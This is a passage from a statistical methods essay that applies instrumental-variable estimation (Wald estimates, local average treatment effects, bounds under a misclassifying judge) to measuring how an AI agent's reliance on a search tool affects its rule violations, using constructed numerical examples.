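Human labels can correct the first stage, but the Wald estimate still counts every extra violation in the arm with the line as an effect of extra reliance. The line could affect violations in other ways. An agent encouraged to use its tools may write longer answers, which give it more chances to break a rule. It may put more effort into a task and take actions it would otherwise have skipped. It may also become more cautious, which would prevent violations.

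Suppose that the line adds 0.02 to the chance of a violation in every run, whether or not the agent relies on the tool. The arm with the line then has 460 violations instead of 440, and even with a perfect judge

estimate = (0.08 + 0.02) / 0.40 = 0.25.

The error is the direct effect divided by the first stage, so it is largest for weak prompts. If the line raised reliance by only 10 percentage points, the same direct effect of 0.02 would double the estimate to 0.40. If the line instead made the agent more cautious and directly prevented 0.02 violations per run, the original estimate would be 0.15. A direct effect also undermines the results that held for any judge. Even if reliance were harmless, the evaluator would see 20 extra violations per 1,000 runs and conclude that reliance was harmful.

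The line can also have a direct effect by changing how heavily the agent relies on the tool, because a yes/no measure does not record degrees of reliance. In 300 of every 1,000 runs, the agent relies on the tool even without the line. If the line led it to copy more from the search results in those runs, and this raised their violation rate by 0.05, the outcome difference would rise by 0.015 and the estimate would be 0.24.

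### Checks for a direct effect

The evaluator can check for a direct effect by running both versions of the prompt with the search tool removed. Reliance is then impossible, so any difference in violations is a direct effect of the prompt. Detecting an effect of 0.02 80% of the time would take about 8,400 runs per arm. If the direct effect is the same when the tool is available, the evaluator can subtract it from the outcome difference. With 5,000 runs in each of the four groups and a perfect judge, this correction raises the standard error of the estimate from about 0.023 to 0.033.

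Removing the tool also prevents any violations that the queries themselves cause. Returning an empty page for every query would still allow those violations, though the agent might then send more queries than usual. Neither version would detect heavier reliance in runs where the agent already relied on the tool.

The evaluator can also add an unrelated line of similar length and tone to the empty arm's prompt. If any extra instruction makes the agent more careful, that effect then occurs in both arms and cancels.

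Another check is to compare estimates from several nudges, which should match if no nudge affects violations directly and reliance does the same harm in every run. Suppose that reliance raises the violation rate by 0.20, that the original line raises reliance by 0.40 and a milder one by 0.20, and that each line also adds 0.02 to the violation rate directly. The estimates are then 0.25 and 0.30, so the evaluator can tell that at least one assumption is false. Comparing the two lines with each other recovers the true effect, (0.10 − 0.06) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.20, because the shared 0.02 cancels. But if the milder line adds only 0.01 directly, both estimates are 0.25 and the check misses the error. This is less likely with nudges that work in different ways, such as a line about tool use and a faster search tool, because their direct effects are less likely to be proportional to their effects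 on reliance.

Bruneel-Zupanc and Beyhum (2024), in *Identification with possibly invalid IVs*, show that two flawed instruments can replace a valid one if their flaws are complementary. One must be as good as random but may affect the outcome directly, while the other may be related to hidden causes but must have no direct effect. In the simplest case, the second only has to change how strongly the first changes the treatment. In the earlier example, the line raised reliance by 0.60 on delivery requests and by 0.20 on billing requests. If the line also has a direct effect of 0.02, it raises the outcome by 0.14 and 0.06 respectively. Dividing the difference in outcome effects, 0.08, by the difference in reliance effects, 0.40, gives the true effect of 0.20. This works only if the direct effect and the effect of reliance are the same for both request types. Difficulty could not replace request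 type, because the line raises reliance by 0.40 on both easy and hard tasks.

### When the effect differs between runs

Two valid nudges can also give different estimates when reliance does more harm in some runs than in others, because each estimate is the average effect in the runs that its nudge changes. Suppose reliance adds 0.10 to the violation rate on easy tasks and 0.30 on hard ones. The original line changes the agent's behaviour equally often on both, so the Wald estimate is 0.20. Another line might raise reliance from 0.1 to 0.7 on easy tasks and from 0.5 to 0.7 on hard ones. The first stage is still 0.40, but three quarters of the runs that this line changes are on easy tasks, so the estimate is 0.15.

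A run is "changed" if the agent would rely on the tool with the line but not without it. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved in 1994 that a valid instrument measures the average effect in changed runs, which economists call the local average treatment effect, or LATE. Runs in which the agent would rely on the tool in both arms, or in neither, have the same violation rate in both arms, so they cancel when we subtract one arm's rate from the other's.

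The proof assumes monotonicity, which means that the line never stops the agent from relying on the tool. This could fail if the line led the agent to search more, find contradictory results and fall back on its own knowledge. Suppose the line starts reliance in 50% of runs, where the effect is 0.04, and stops it in 10%, where the effect is 0.30. The outcome difference is 0.020 − 0.030 = −0.010 and the estimate is −0.025, although reliance causes violations in both groups. A few runs in which the line stops reliance do no harm if an equal number in which it starts reliance have the same outcomes, because the two groups then cancel.

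### The same run with and without the line

Monotonicity compares a run with the same run in the other arm, but "the same run" has no clear meaning for an agent that samples its words at random. The agent may act differently each time it attempts a task, even with an identical prompt. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines its random choices, doesn't solve this problem. The line changes the probabilities of the words that follow, so the same seed can lead to an unrelated run.

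The number of reversals depends on how we pair runs without the line with runs that have it, and the same data fit both pairings below. On easy tasks, the agent relies on the tool in 10% of runs without the line and 50% of runs with it. If we pair every relying run without the line with a relying run that has it, 40% of pairs switch to relying on the tool and none reverse. If we pair runs at random, 45% switch and 5% reverse.

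A condition on probabilities avoids this problem. Ura (2019), in *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression with Misclassification*, studies effects on quantiles and requires only that the instrument never lower the probability of the behaviour, whatever the hidden causes of the outcome. This allows individual reversals. A similar condition works for averages. Let d be the amount by which the line raises the probability of reliance on a task, and β the average effect of reliance on that task. If chance alone decides in which attempts at a task the agent relies on the tool, then

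Wald estimate = average of (d × β) / average of d.

This is a weighted average of the effects on different tasks, with more weight on tasks that respond more to the line. The weights are sensible as long as d is not negative for any task.

Evaluators can check this more directly than economists can, because an agent can attempt the same task many times in each arm. With a hundred attempts per arm, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 0.07, so an evaluator could detect only large falls on a single task. Pooling similar tasks can improve the precision. If the agent always chooses the most likely word and the search results are stored, each task has only one possible run with the line and one without it, and the evaluator can observe both.

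### Bounds on this effect when the judge makes mistakes

If the line does not affect the judge's errors, the Wald estimate from flags still overstates the effect by a factor of 1 / (1 − a0 − a1). Calvi, Lewbel and Tommasi (2022), in *LATE with Missing or Mismeasured Treatment*, show that a0 and a1 must be the judge's error rates in changed runs. The judge that misses reliance in 10% of relying runs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones has a miss rate of 20% in changed runs, because half of those runs are on hard tasks. Human labels on all relying runs would instead give a miss rate of 27% without the line and 23% with it.

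The limits from Ura described earlier, which rule out only errors that depend on the line, apply to the LATE. The lower limit is the outcome difference, which is 0.08 in the running example. The upper limit is that difference divided by a minimum for the share of changed runs. To calculate this minimum, we take the four combinations of flag and violation, add up the absolute differences between the arms in how common each one is, and halve the sum. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, the minimum is 0.28, the same as the measured first stage, so the range is 0.08 to 0.286, as it was under a constant effect.

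The upper limit can be lower than the Wald estimate. Suppose a judge flags 90% of relying runs that contain a violation and 40% of all other runs. Among the 400 changed runs per 1,000, the line adds 132 flagged runs with a violation but removes 32 flagged runs without one. The measured first stage is therefore 0.10, which gives a Wald estimate of 0.80. Ura's calculation uses all four differences and gives a lower limit of 13.2% for the share of runs that are changed, so the effect is at most 0.61.

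Using more judges can also lower the upper limit. It falls from 0.286 to 0.260 with two judges that err independently at rates of 0.10 and 0.20, and to 0.230 with three. Ura's proof does not require independent errors, so the limit remains valid if the judges share mistakes, although it may fall less.

*Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* obtains narrower limits with a stricter model of error. In one constructed example, Ura's limits are 0.3 and 0.6, while the new limits are both 0.6, the true value. The model assumes that the line does not change the overall share of runs that the judge gets wrong. Even a judge with constant error rates can violate this assumption. With error rates of 0.10 on non-relying runs and 0.20 on relying runs, the judge is wrong in 13% of runs without the line and 17% with it, because the line makes reliance more common. An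 extension in the paper's appendix drops the assumption.

Ura shows that the judge's flags contain no information about the effect if the judge's errors may depend on the line in any way. The upper limit must then come from the outcomes alone, and for a yes/no outcome it is always 1. A graded outcome can give a much lower limit. For example, if the severity score is 0.10 + 0.20 T* + 0.40 U with no random noise, the line moves 40% of runs to a different score. It therefore changes the behaviour in at least 40% of runs, and the effect is between 0.08 and 0.20. The upper limit here equals the true effect, even though the evaluator has not used a judge. Random noise in the score would raise the limit.

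### Yanagi's method with an extra variable

Takahide Yanagi's *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* uses an extra variable V to identify the LATE exactly. The method applies Lewbel's idea within each arm to find the judge's error rates, uses them to correct the reliance rates, and puts the corrected rates into the Wald estimate. The error rates may differ between the arms if V has at least three values, but they must be the same if V has only two.

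In each arm, the judge's errors must be non-differential and the judge must perform better than chance. V must change how often the agent relies on the tool but not the judge's error rates within an arm. V may affect violations directly, but within an arm it must not change the difference in violation rates between runs that rely on the tool and runs that don't. This difference must not be zero.

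Confounding makes the requirement about the gap hard to meet, because a variable that changes how often the agent relies on the tool usually also changes which tasks it relies on it for. Suppose V is the speed of the search tool, with three settings. Without the line, the agent's rates of reliance at these settings are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on easy tasks and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on hard ones, respectively. The line adds 0.4 to every rate. The method then gives an effect of 0.268, the same wrong answer the Mahajan–Hu calculation gave. The method would give the right answer under the narrow form of confounding that the constant-sum method allows.

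Randomising V does not solve this. The 2017 version of Yanagi's paper argues that a randomly assigned V leaves the gap unchanged, but the derivation assumes that V is unrelated to what the agent would do in either arm. The method requires V to change reliance, which such a variable could not do.

A second judge is a better candidate, because its verdict is related to reliance but doesn't change it. If its errors are non-differential and independent of the first judge's, the gap stays constant even with confounding. Yanagi's theorem allows error rates that depend on the line only if the second judge can give at least three verdicts, such as "yes", "unclear" and "no". If V has more than three values, the spare equations can be used to test the assumptions.

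### Letting the judge answer "unclear"

Calvi and colleagues use two indicators of the behaviour. One should equal 1 only when the behaviour almost certainly occurred, and the other only when it almost certainly did not. A judge that can answer "unclear" supplies both. Suppose that it answers "yes" in 60% of relying runs and "no" in 50% of non-relying runs, and "unclear" in all the rest. In the running example, with hidden difficulty included, 1,000 runs per arm would give these counts:

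| | Without the line | With the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" verdicts | 180 | 420 | +240 |
| Violations among them | 114 | 234 | +120 |
| "No" verdicts | 350 | 150 | −200 |
| Violations among them | 85 | 25 | −60 |

The first two differences give 120 / 240 = 0.50, the violation rate in changed runs when the agent relies on the tool. The last two give 60 / 200 = 0.30, the rate in changed runs when it does not. The effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The evaluator does not need to know how often the judge answers "unclear" or assume that these answers are random. Counting them as "no" would give a Wald estimate of 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.33.

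The result is exact if "yes" and "no" are never wrong. The judge's errors must also be non-differential in changed runs and unaffected by the line. If the judge answers "yes" in 5% of non-relying runs and "no" in 5% of relying runs, the estimate rises to 0.24. The estimate stays above the true effect, and so can serve as an upper limit, as long as each answer is more common in the runs where it is correct. If the judge must always answer "yes" or "no", the method gives the ordinary Wald estimate, so any improvement comes from letting the judge abstain.

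Two ordinary judges can also provide the indicators. A run counts as "yes" if both flag it, "no" if neither does, and "unclear" otherwise. With error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 and independent errors, the estimate is 0.214, compared with 0.286 from one judge. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, the estimate from two judges is 0.242.

This method fails if the prompt changes how the judge scores a given run. If the line made the judge more likely to report reliance, so that it answered "yes" in 70% of relying runs and "no" in 40% of the others, the estimate from the table would become 0.23.

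Tommasi and Zhang (2022), in *Identifying Program Benefits When Participation Is Misreported*, extend the method to instruments with several values. For an evaluator with several prompts, the result is a weighted average of the effects in the runs where switching from one prompt to the next changes reliance. Switching from any prompt to another must shift reliance in the same direction, if at all, in every run, and the judge's error rates must be the same in each group of runs that a switch changes. In simulations with 2,000 observations and a true effect of 1, the average estimate was 1.44 when unclear answers were counted as "no", 1.10 when they were dropped, and 1.00 with the two indicators.

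| Method | What it gives | May the judge's errors depend on the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Ura, using flags and outcomes | A range | No |
| Ura, using outcomes only | A wider range, up to 1 for a yes/no outcome | Yes |
| Yanagi, V with two values | The exact effect | No |
| Yanagi, V with three or more values | The exact effect | Yes |
| Calvi and colleagues | The exact effect if "yes" and "no" are never wrong | No |
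| Tommasi and Zhang | The same, for several prompts | No |

When the effect varies, the Wald estimator corrected with human labels in each arm also estimates the LATE, even if the judge's errors depend on the line.

### Which effect a safety evaluator needs

Economists disagree about how useful the LATE is. Ura notes that Angus Deaton, James Heckman and Sergio Urzúa have urged caution about it, while Imbens recommends reporting it because estimates for wider groups often need less credible assumptions. Tommasi and Zhang cite the argument that the LATE matters in its own right when the instrument is an intervention, such as a policy change. A prompt line is such an intervention if the operator might deploy it. If the evaluator invented the line only for the experiment, the runs it changes have no special importance.

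An operator deciding whether to add the line needs only the outcome difference. Someone deciding whether to remove the tool needs the effect in runs where the agent relies on it now. If reliance adds 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.30 on hard ones, the average effect in those runs is 0.267, because 250 of the 300 are on hard tasks. Ending reliance would then prevent 8 violations per 100 runs, but using the LATE of 0.20 would give an estimate of only 6. An experiment that removes the tool would therefore estimate this effect better.

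To estimate overall risk, the evaluator needs the average effect over all deployment runs. The prompt-line experiment leaves this very uncertain, even with a perfect judge and no reversals. In 300 of every 1,000 runs, the agent relies on the tool in both arms, so nobody sees what would happen without reliance. In another 300, it relies on the tool in neither arm, so nobody sees what would happen with it. If we allow every possible outcome in these cases, the average effect could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.52. The width of this range equals the share of runs in which the line does not change reliance, so prompts that moved reliance from 10% to 90% would reduce the width from 0.60 to 0.20.

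To narrow the range further, the evaluator has to assume something about the runs that the prompt did not change. Comparing prompts of different strengths can show whether the effect is larger or smaller in runs that change only under a stronger prompt. *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment* studies this kind of variation using Indonesian survey data. It finds that the return to upper secondary or higher education differs between people and never rises as their hidden costs of schooling increase. If the effect of reliance hardly changed with the strength of the prompt, applying the estimate to all runs would be more reasonable.

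The mix of tasks can also differ between the experiment and deployment. With a record of each task's difficulty, the evaluator could estimate the effect separately for easy and hard tasks and weight the results by how common each is in deployment. If the effect is 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.30 on hard ones, and 80% of deployment tasks are easy, the average would be 0.14 instead of 0.20.
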